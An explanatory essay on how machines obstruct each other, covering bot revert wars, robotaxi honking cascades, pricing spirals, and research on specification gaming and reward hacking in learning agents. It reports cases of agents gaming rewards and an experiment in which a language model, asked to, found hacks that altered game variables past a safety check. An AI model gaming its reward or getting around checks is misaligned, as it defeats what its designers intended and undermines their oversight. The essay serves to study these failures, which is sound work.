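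A redirect is a page that forwards readers from one title to another. When someone renames an article, its old redirects still lead to the previous title, which is now a redirect itself, so bots point them straight to the new title. One editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around its dash, and Xqbot updated the redirects. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, running the same code as Xqbot, updated the redirects again. The log shows DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work on 25 pages in the space of a few minutes, but any disagreement was between the two editors, who may simply have followed a style guide that had changed in the meantime.

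Some pairs of bots did get in each other's way:

| Bots | What each was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RussBot and Cydebot | RussBot moved articles out of category names that redirected elsewhere; Cydebot carried out editors' decisions to rename categories | An administrator told Cydebot about a new name but left the old redirect in place, so the bots moved the same articles back and forth |
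| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics; FrescoBot shortened links that repeated their own text | Mathbot wrote the longer form of link, FrescoBot shortened it, and Mathbot's next daily update restored it, with 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | AnomieBOT repaired broken references; CyberBot II added archived copies to references with dead links | A bug made CyberBot II cut out part of the reference, which AnomieBOT then restored, with 396 reverts on 15 pages |

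The exchange between Mathbot and FrescoBot was slow because FrescoBot visited Mathbot's lists only every month or two, although Mathbot updated them every day. It therefore lasted two and a half years before anyone raised it. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 41 reverts in four days on a single article, about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Their owners had no quarrel and wanted the references intact.

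In all three exchanges, the bots repeatedly undid each other's work. A revert doesn't reduce a bot's ability to act, because the bot can edit again at its next run, so these exchanges were mutual obstruction rather than combat. If "ability to act" included getting a lasting result, nearly every obstruction would count as combat.

### What a log can and cannot show

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of reverts between bots on articles were real conflict, and their most cautious estimate is no more than 4%. The 0.5% figure comes from 3,007 reverts, which include known bot fights, cases they could not classify and cases with "revert" in the summary. They counted a revert only if it came within 180 days of the original edit and the same two bots had more than one revert on that page.

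This filter keeps only 1,722 of the roughly 3,400 English reverts already labelled as bot fights, so the 0.5% figure excludes about half of the known fights. Even with all of them included, known fights make up only 1.39% of English bot reverts. The replication seems right that conflict was rare, though the exact percentage depends on how strictly conflict is defined.

The classification also relied on edit summaries, the short notes that bots leave with their edits. A summary reflects what the programmer expected the bot to do. When CyberBot II was cutting references out of articles, it still labeled those edits as "rescuing" sources. Geiger and Halfaker knew about this problem and checked samples of the actual changes for each type of edit, and they found some of the conflicts that way.

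An investigator can therefore use a log of reverts to decide where to look. Quick, repeated reverts on the same page deserve attention, and a single revert after five years probably doesn't. But repeated reverts don't always mean conflict. Some Wikipedia bots add a notice when an administrator locks a page, and others remove it when the lock expires. On a page that administrators often lock, these edits can look like a fight lasting years, even though the bots are doing two parts of the same job. The log doesn't include the bots' instructions or the human decisions that triggered their edits.

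Robot logs can also leave it unclear whether two machines are cooperating or working against each other. If one warehouse robot puts a crate down and another repeatedly takes it away, the log is consistent with both a planned handoff and a conflict over where the crate should go. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what job each robot was given.

### Robotaxis in a car park

In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco car park complained that driverless taxis were waking them up by honking. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had rented the car park to park them overnight. The Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes one neighbour, Randol White, who was at first pleased to have quiet electric cars there instead of baseball crowds, but no longer found the honking funny after two weeks of it at all hours.

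Waymo told CBS News that the noise came from a recently added feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which makes a car honk if another car reverses too close to it. The feature worked well in the city, but the company "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

On a street, a reversing car usually has a driver who hears the horn and brakes. In the car park, the reversing cars were also Waymos, and dozens of them were manoeuvring in a small space. A test on city streets would have missed the problem because most of the other cars would have had human drivers. Tests of the parcel robots missed their fault for the same reason, because they used boxes instead of other robots.

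heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions. A honk alone can't cause one, because honking doesn't bring a car any closer to its neighbours. The missing link appears in techyes' *Waymo honking san francisco parking lot depot fix not working*, which describes a queue of taxis waiting on the road to get in. One of them reversed towards the others. The next car honked and backed away, which brought it too close to the car behind, and that car honked and backed away in turn. So the horn rule made the noise, and another rule, apparently one for keeping clear of approaching cars, passed the disturbance down the line.

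This was interference, but hardly combat. The horn did no damage to the car in front, the cars lost at most some time, and the noise affected the neighbours far more than the taxis. The exchange wasn't really mutual either, since each car in the queue reacted to the one ahead and disturbed the one behind. The commotion grew because more cars became involved, while each car's response stayed the same size.

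Repairs took several attempts. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that residents still heard honking after the first software patch. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby and livestreamed the car park, told techyes that Waymo then closed a cul-de-sac where its cars were getting stuck. After a couple of quiet days, the queue formed outside. The restrictions seem to have applied only within the car park, so the cars began honking at each other again a few metres away. Later, a Waymo director, Vishay Nihalani, announced on Tung's livestream that the cars no longer honked at each other.

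### A collision on a warehouse grid

The Ocado fire caused much more damage but shows much less sign of a fight. Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses in which robots drive on a grid and collect groceries from crates stacked beneath it. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, in south-east London, and a fire started. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that fifteen fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended, that some 800 staff left the building, and that the fire was not under control until after two the next morning. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), nobody was hurt, the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was running again within two days.

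Ingenia's *Hives of activity* explains that each Ocado robot gets clearance to move to a particular place and signals when it has left a square, so that another robot may enter. This traffic rule is meant to prevent collisions, and it should work even if a robot breaks down without warning. The robots aren't a swarm in the sense used here, because a control system directs their movements.

On the public evidence, the collision that damaged three Ocado robots was an accident. Combat requires machines to act against each other, and damage to all three doesn't show that they did, because a collision can damage even a robot that was standing still. Ocado's statement mentions only one collision and doesn't describe what any of the robots did beforehand.

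Ocado Group says the collision caused the fire but does not say what caused the collision. A mechanical failure, a programming mistake or an unforeseen combination of movements could have caused it. Citing Erith as an example of robots' behaviour emerging from simple rules would be a stretch, because nothing published shows that the rules produced the collision.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

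The best example of escalation without physical contact is the pricing of an out-of-print biology textbook. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon and found used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Michael Eisen, a biologist, followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. If $b_k$ is bordeebook's price after round $k$, then

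$$b_{k+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_k \approx 1.2684\, b_k.$$

Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27%, doubling them about every three days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *algorithmic pricing on amazon* (2011) gives the same multipliers, rounded to 127% and 99.83%.

The sellers' multipliers closely reproduce the prices Eisen recorded. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, two full rounds and one more markup by bordeebook give $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight further rounds give about $23,698,700, and the recorded peak, on 18 April 2011, was $23,698,655.93. The differences are about the size expected from rounding the multipliers. At the same rate, a copy priced at $100 would have taken about 52 rounds, or just over seven weeks, to reach that peak.

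Neither rule looks strange alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook charged 27% more because it didn't own the book. It may have been relying on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and planning to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have settled on one price. Together they drove prices up because the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have caused a spiral, though a smaller markup would have made it slower.

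An inspector could find the parcel robots' missing force limit by reading one robot's program, but would need both booksellers' programs to find their problem, and those programs belonged to rival firms.

The exchange was mutual and repeated, and it clearly escalated. Both sellers probably lost the chance of a sale. But each program could still set whatever price its rule produced, so neither lost any ability to act, and the episode falls short of combat. An upper limit on the price in either program would have stopped the escalation. Instead, it continued until someone noticed. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 27% higher.

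### Aggression as a setting

No one instructed these machines to harm each other. Researchers sometimes make swarms aggressive deliberately, but those studies answer a different question. *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches* (Raviv, 2026) simulates robots searching for food to explore the conditions under which early humans might have become more sociable. The degree of sociality is a parameter of the model, and the study compares social and aggressive agents when food is plentiful and when it is scarce.

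In the short term, the social agents usually did better in both settings. This early lead was especially useful where food was scarce, because the agents could gather as much as possible before it ran out. Where food was plentiful, being more social was a consistent advantage only without aggressive competition.

Raviv designed the simulation to include aggressive agents, and its results show which agents gather more food. A recording or log of the robots might look much like one from a swarm in which aggression had arisen without instruction. The simulation can help show when aggression leads to gathering more food, but it offers no evidence about how often robots become aggressive without being made to.

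## Telling specification gaming from emergence and from error

The model made Raviv's simulated robots aggressive. Robots can also become aggressive because aggression scores well, which is specification gaming if nobody wanted it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

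The DeepMind team had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without any stacking.

### One tug-of-war, five explanations

In the parcel building, two robots with the take rule above the push rule took a parcel from each other's trays until a battery ran out. The cause was a hand-written tree, but someone watching the corridor could see the same thing in each of these cases:

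| Explanation | What the designers wrote | Why the robots keep taking the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Training that pays a point for each parcel picked up | Snatching earns a point every second; a delivery takes a minute |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Training that pays for deliveries and penalises taking parcels from trays, but with only one robot in the building | The robots learned to take any parcel in reach, which was fine while there were no other trays |
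| Emergent behaviour | The hand-written tree | Each robot follows its rules, and the to-and-fro appears only when two of them meet |
| Harmful feature interaction | Two new features: stop when a robot is close, and rescue parcels from robots that have stood still for five seconds | Each robot stops for the other and then looks broken down |
| Programming error | A design that forbids taking parcels from trays | The programmer forgot to include the check |

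Gaming and programming errors are easy to confuse because both involve a human mistake. In gaming, the robots do what the score rewards and the mistake is in the score, whereas in a programming error the program departs from its written design.

Specification gaming and error can occur together. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was learning to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A programming error in the simulator made this possible. The sliding still counts as gaming because Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward.

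In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right but the agent learns the wrong thing from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. It could still find its way around obstacles, so this was a different failure from that of an agent that loses its abilities and gets stuck. Misspecification and misgeneralisation can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

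Emergent behaviour may be welcome or unwelcome, and an optimiser may or may not have favoured it, so it can also be specification gaming. A feature interaction is more specific, because an investigator can name the two features and switch one off. Such an interaction can also happen inside a single robot.

### What "reward hacking" adds

Many researchers use "reward hacking" for specification gaming in which the specification is a reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with the proxy reward that the agent is trained on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

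$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect. Suppose the two parcel robots can deliver two parcels a minute between them, or snatch one parcel back and forth sixty times. If the proxy counts pick-ups and the true reward counts deliveries, delivering gets 2 and 2, while snatching gets 60 and 0. The pair is hackable, and this was so before anyone trained a robot.

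A reward that leaves something out isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and bedroom, changing which rooms it cleans can't raise the reward while making the house dirtier overall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would earn more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

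That result depends on the robot having a short list of options. If the robot can also choose among them at random, in any proportions, Skalse and colleagues prove that the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the rewards is the same for every policy. Nearly every reward that people write is therefore hackable in this sense, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict what a particular robot will do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point about whether the resulting policy does any harm.

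*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what an investigator needs. It counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than some baseline policy achieves. By this definition, the trained robots are reward hacking if they deliver no parcels and the hand-written tree delivered ten a day.

### Can a hand-written tree game its specification?

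The argument that the parcel robots' fight was not gaming is short:

1. Specification gaming requires something that selects behaviour by its score.
2. A fixed, hand-written tree selects nothing by score.
3. So a fight that such a tree produces is not specification gaming.

The first premise isn't explicit in the definition. Krakovna and colleagues even introduce the idea with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. That story involves no learning algorithm. If literal compliance with a bad instruction counts as specification gaming, the parcel robots were gaming their tree, and so is almost any machine that follows a badly written rule.

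But their technical cases are about learning agents, and they attribute gaming to the power of the search, since a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Skalse and colleagues likewise describe optimising as a search through candidate policies that tends towards higher proxy reward. Limiting the term "specification gaming" to optimisers is partly a choice about wording, but it seems a good one because the remedies differ. If an optimiser games a score, the designer has to repair the score, or the next round of training may find another loophole, whereas a bad rule in a fixed tree stays repaired once someone corrects it.

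The second premise holds for most hand-written trees, but not for those that use the utility-sorted fallback mentioned earlier. That fallback selects behaviour by a score while the robot is running.

A more serious objection is that somebody or something chose the tree. Suppose a company tries fifty trees on robot A, with a rival robot in the building, and keeps the one that delivers the most parcels in an hour. That tree might make robot A shove the rival into a corner. It is as fixed as the original tree, and no leaf in it computes a score, yet the robot shoves because shoving scored well in the trials. If the company wanted both robots to work, this is specification gaming, but the optimiser is the company's selection procedure, which finished before the robot was deployed.

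A fight counts as specification gaming only if some process selected the tree by its score and the fight helped the tree get selected. That process can be a person who keeps whichever version tests best.

### Trees produced by evolution

Artificial evolution starts with random behaviour trees, scores each one and breeds the next generation mainly from the high scorers. Behaviour trees suit this well because the program can move a branch from one tree to another and mutate single leaves and numbers.

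Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, evolved a tree for 25 kilobots, which are small, cheap robots that move by vibrating. The robots started in a nest, and beyond a 10 cm gap lay a food region, both marked out by a projector. A robot that entered the food region counted as carrying food until it returned to the nest. The fitness function, as researchers call the score in evolution, was

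$$f = k \cdot \frac{\text{food collected}}{\text{food}_{\max}},$$

where $\text{food}_{\max}$ is what the swarm would collect by shuttling along the shortest path, and $k$ penalises trees that nearly fill the robots' tiny memory. With the paper's speeds and distances, the maximum comes to 300 items in a five-minute trial.

Each population had 25 trees and evolved for 200 generations, with ten simulated trials per tree. The researchers repeated the process 25 times. The best tree scored 0.075 (about 22 items) in fresh simulations and 0.058 (about 17 items) on real robots. It had scored 0.104 during evolution, so luck probably contributed to its selection.

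After one generation, the best trees only drove forward, but they scored about 0.03 because some kilobots veer so badly that they curve through the food and back into the nest. This does bring food home, so it is a poor solution rather than gaming. Jones and colleagues report no fighting between the robots. It is hard to see how fighting could have helped, since food never ran out, no robot could take another's, and all 25 ran the same tree for a shared score.

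A year later, some of the same researchers moved evolution onto the robots themselves in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019). They put nine robots in an arena with a frisbee to push towards one wall. The score was the frisbee's average speed in that direction, as a fraction of a robot's top speed. Each robot kept a population of 256 trees, tested them in its own simulator and shared its best ones with the others. Every two minutes, it loaded its fittest tree and ran it in the arena.

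The researchers did 20 16-minute runs. By the end, the trees averaged 0.21 in simulation, but the real swarm reached only 0.085 in its final two minutes. In four runs, it was moving the frisbee the wrong way.

When the researchers analysed a successful tree, they found an unplanned strategy. A single robot running it often pushed the frisbee in a circle, but two robots together pushed it fairly steadily in the right direction because each corrected the other's turns. A collision-avoidance branch, which the researchers had written by hand and put above every evolved tree, helped to keep the pair apart. Nobody had designed the interaction between these two features that produced the cooperation. Since the frisbee went where the researchers wanted, this was emergence without gaming.

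The same tree had 134 nodes, and an automatic tool cut it to 9 without changing what it did. Evolution keeps whatever is in a high-scoring tree, useful or not, so finding an attack in an evolved tree doesn't prove that the attack helped it to score.

In *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022), 100 simulated agents evolved while they worked, each controlled by its own behavior tree. An agent's genome was a string of bits, which a grammar (a set of rules for building valid trees) translated into a tree. Agents that came near each other exchanged genomes and bred new ones from those they had collected. The swarm had to bring food to a hub or clear debris away from it, and a run succeeded if the swarm moved more than 80% of the items.

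The fitness function rewarded varied trees and visits to new places. It also used the output of the agent's own tree. An agent gained 1 point when a leaf registered that its goal had been met and another when the root returned success, and it lost 2 for breaking a constraint. The function didn't count food or debris. With this score, the swarm succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 9.3% for the researchers' earlier method, which used scores hand-tuned to each task.

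The evolved trees stopped working when evolution stopped. Of 3,235 trees, 97.8% could do only one part of the job, such as picking food up, and a hundred copies of the fittest agent failed at both tasks. It seems fairer to call this a failure to work outside the conditions of training than to call it gaming, although a high score with no food at the hub looks like gaming. The score was meant for a swarm whose members keep changing their trees, and that swarm did bring food to the hub.

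When Neupane and Goodrich mixed more kinds of agents from the earlier method, the agents interfered with each other, presumably because those that could do only part of a task held up those that could do all of it. An agent that picks up food and never drops it obstructs the others, but nothing suggests that obstructing them raised its score.

### Policies that a language model writes as code

A language model can take evolution's place by writing a program and revising it based on its score. Gallego (2026) tested this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two simulated games with ten agents each. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play with a beam. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river.

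All ten agents ran the same Python program, and the model revised it three times. Half of the refined programs came from a model that saw only its previous code and the average reward per agent. In the other half, the model also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The instruction in both cases was to maximise the reward per agent. Efficiency here is the total reward that the ten agents earned per time step:

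| Game | Model | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |

In Gathering, a program written from reward alone contained a small combat system. It made an agent fire when it could knock out an opponent straight ahead, turn to get such a shot, or chase an opponent that had already taken one hit. A program written with the social measures divided the map into territories and never fired.

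The combat was unlikely to be gaming, because it didn't pay. The model's score was an average over all ten agents, so an apple that one agent won from another added nothing. Gallego says that the combat wasted actions. It can't have wasted many on average, given how close the scores for Gathering are. (With about 120 apples regrowing every 25 steps, the ceiling is about 4.8 apples a step, so Gemini's programs had almost nothing left to gain.)

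The model may have taken the idea of fighting from its prompt, which describes a beam that removes "rivals" and lists a ready-made function called "exploitative_action". Gallego calls the framing neutral, and the prompt does say that all agents run the same code. The model that wrote the peaceful program was also given a hint, a number labelled "peace", so we can't tell whether it dropped the fighting because fighting scored badly or because the label suggested that it should. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes the concern that some supposed gaming by language models may really be a failure of capability, and a pointless combat system could well be such a failure.

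Gallego found no reward hacking in these experiments. In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for hacks, and it found five. The programs had access to the live game, and the safety check blocked actions such as opening files but didn't stop a program from changing the game's variables. One hack set the other agents' time out of play to infinity. In Cleanup, against nine simple apple collectors, this raised the cheating agent's reward from 17 to 103. The largest gain from any hack was 59-fold. These results show that the loopholes existed and that a model could find them when asked, but not that it would find them unprompted.

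### Hide-and-seek

The best-known case of gaming among many agents is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers got the opposite. Seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

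| Games played, roughly | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

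Each team was rewarded for the other's loss, so the agents were supposed to thwart each other, and only their methods could be specification gaming. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not box surfing. An agent can surf on a box because it can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and if it grips the box beneath it, the box moves with it.

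Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth stage of the agents' progress and later list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that exploited inaccuracies in the simulation. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the researchers wanted the agents to discover tools but had not meant boxes to work that way. Krakovna and colleagues say that ingenious solutions and gaming lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

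Another trick is much easier to classify as specification gaming. Packt Hub reports that, without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would in rare cases take a box and run away with it endlessly. This keeps a hider out of sight, but it isn't really playing hide-and-seek. In the published version, agents that stray too far lose 10 points.

### A test for gaming

These cases suggest a test for any fight between machines, which is to change the score so that the behaviour earns nothing and then repeat the training, evolution or rewriting. If the behaviour disappears, the score was probably sustaining it. The penalty for running away in hide-and-seek was a change of this kind.

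The selection needs to be repeated after the score is changed, because a trained agent that has stopped learning will carry on as before whatever its score. Even an agent that is still learning may take a while to adapt. Shah and colleagues describe one that earned points for chopping down trees and became so good at it that it wiped out the forest. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

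In a contest, a behavior should count as an improvement if a team does better with it than without it against the same opponents. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes so seekers couldn't surf on them, probably because small teams ran out of time. Locking the boxes may still have been better than leaving them unlocked for the seekers.

The test also doesn't distinguish gaming from success. The hiders would presumably stop building shelters if hiding no longer earned points, so shelter-building passes the test, yet the researchers were delighted with it. A behaviour that passes is gaming only if it also defeats what the designers wanted.

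For the tug-of-war in the parcel building, the designers would reward deliveries instead of pick-ups and retrain the robots. In the gaming case, the robots should then stop snatching. In the misgeneralisation case, the score already rewards deliveries, so the snatching would continue until the training included a second robot. The other three cases have no score to change, so somebody has to rewrite the rules.

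## Agents rewarded only for collecting that learn to attack

Agents rewarded only for collecting can also learn to fight, because getting a rival out of the way leaves more for them to collect. The best-known demonstration uses Gathering, the apple game from Gallego's experiments. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play the original, two-player version.

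### The Gathering game

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1 point, and a new one replaces it some steps after an agent takes it. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. An agent that the beam hits twice disappears from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

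The agents learned by deep Q-learning. Each had a neural network that took in the part of the grid around the agent and estimated, for each of the eight actions, how much reward would follow. After an action, training adjusted the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $s$ is what the agent observed, $a$ is what it did, $r$ is the reward it got and $s'$ is what it observed next. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$, which was 0.99 by default, makes later rewards count slightly less. An agent either took the action with the highest estimate or picked one at random. It picked at random every time at the start of training and a tenth of the time by the end.

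This explains how an agent can learn to attack without being rewarded for it. The shot that removes the rival has $r = 0$, but the situation after it, with all the apples free, leads to more reward than the one before. The adjustment passes some of that value back to the shot and, over many games, to the steps the agent took to line it up. The process involves no concept of a rival, since each agent's learning rule treats the other agent as part of the environment.

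Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each version and measured how often they fired, counting only the time when both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples returned more slowly or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

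The agents' own settings also affected how often they attacked. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, which makes sense because the benefit of an attack comes only later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples and so needs more capacity. But agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less, because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

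The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment is now dated, but the experiment's logic is simple enough to check by hand.

### What an attack is worth

Suppose one apple appears every 5 steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.1 apples per step. If one agent removes the other for 25 steps, it collects 5 apples in that time instead of 2.5. If aiming takes 4 steps, during which it collects nothing, it misses out on 0.4 apples, so its net gain is 2.1 apples.

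The attacker gains because its rival collects less, so fighting didn't help in Gallego's version of Gathering, where the score was an average over all the agents.

Now suppose that an agent needs 2 steps to reach and take an apple, so that it can never collect more than 0.5 per step:

| A new apple every | Collected in 25 steps with a rival | Collected in 25 steps alone | Cost of aiming | Net gain from attacking |
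|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 steps | 2.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 steps | 6.25 | 12.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| 1 step | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, each agent already collects as fast as it can move, so removing the rival gains nothing and the aiming is wasted. Leibo and colleagues found that even the most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack when apples were very abundant, and they give the same explanation.

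The gain is largest at a middling supply of apples and shrinks as they become scarcer, because a monopoly on very few apples yields little. So this arithmetic doesn't explain why agents kept getting more aggressive as apples became scarcer. One likely reason is that agents with few apples to collect spend much of their time waiting, and they can aim while they wait without losing any apples.

The calculation also leaves out missed shots and the fact that removing a rival in Gathering takes two hits. It ignores discounting too, which makes later apples count for less in training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the net gain only from 2.1 to about 1.7, but with $\gamma = 0.8$ the attack would produce a small net loss. The most important omission is retaliation, since the rival also has a beam and can shoot back.

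### Greed and fear

Game theorists describe such situations with four payoffs, which depend on whether each agent cooperates or defects. In Gathering, cooperating means leaving the other agent alone and defecting means attacking it. Using the apple example, suppose a round lasts 29 steps, 4 for aiming and 25 for removal, and the apples that an agent misses while aiming go to waste. If both agents attack, neither collects apples while aiming, and each wins half of the duels.

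| Payoff | This agent | The other agent | Apples per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, reward | Collects | Collects | 2.9 |
| $T$, temptation | Attacks | Collects | 5.0 |
| $S$, sucker | Collects | Attacks | 0.4 |
| $P$, punishment | Attacks | Attacks | 2.5 |

The situation is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if at least one of two motives to attack is present. Greed means $T > R$, so that attacking a peaceful agent pays better than peace. Fear means $P > S$, so that fighting back pays better than being a victim. All of these hold for the apples. An agent gains by attacking whatever the other one does, yet two attackers collect 2.5 apples each when they could have had 2.9. When greed and fear both hold in a social dilemma, game theorists call it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

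With a new apple every step, as in the last row of the earlier table, an agent would get 14.5 apples per round if both agents were peaceful and only 12.5 if it attacked a peaceful agent, so greed would no longer be a motive. Fear would remain, because an agent under attack still does better by shooting back (6.25 apples) than by continuing to collect (2), but neither agent would have a reason to attack first.

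Leibo and colleagues measured the game's payoffs by matching aggressive and peaceful agents against each other. The aggressive agents had trained with scarce apples and long removals, and the peaceful ones with plentiful apples and short removals. Most of the versions that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The fear condition, that an agent facing an aggressive opponent does better by being aggressive too, held because two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time.

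Removing another agent from the game like this is combat in the full sense, because the agent can't act at all while it is out. It wasn't specification gaming here, because Leibo and colleagues wanted to see what the agents would learn, but the same behavior would be if a company used this reward to train a team of fruit-picking agents.

### Fighting that protects the apples

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a game, now usually called Harvest, in which apples can run out for good, unlike in Gathering. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing a new apple if at least five other apples are within two squares, and a 1% chance if only one or two are. If there are none, no apple grows there for the rest of the game. In Harvest, one hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps and, as in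 Gathering, earns the attacker no reward.

Training went through three phases:

1. **Up to about 900 games,** the agents wandered around collecting apples, which stayed plentiful. They found no benefit in the beam and quickly learned not to use it.
2. **From about 900 to 1,500 games,** they became so good at collecting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random.
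3. **After about 1,500 games,** they discovered that removing a rival from a nearly bare patch left its apples for them. They then learned to attack when apples were less and less scarce. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

The fighting helped to save the orchard because agents that are out of the game can't pick apples, which gives the trees time to recover. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

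In another version, only one agent in twelve had a beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it picked apples slowly enough for them to grow back. It earned more than the other agents, which generally stripped the rest of the map. This shows that exclusion can make a shared stock worth conserving, though it isn't combat, since the other eleven couldn't hit back. When every agent had a beam and walls made parts of the map easy to defend, the harvest became more unequal. The first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time.

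The agents fought more than was best for the group. Perolat and colleagues also mixed trained taggers and non-taggers in different proportions. Late in training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mixture, so each agent had an incentive to tag. But the average return was highest when seven of the agents did not tag.

### Larger crowds and different rewards

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform that can run up to a million learning agents at once. One of its demonstrations, also called gathering, puts many agents in a world with limited food. The agents can eat the food straight away or kill other agents to have it to themselves. After training, they rushed to the food first, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other.

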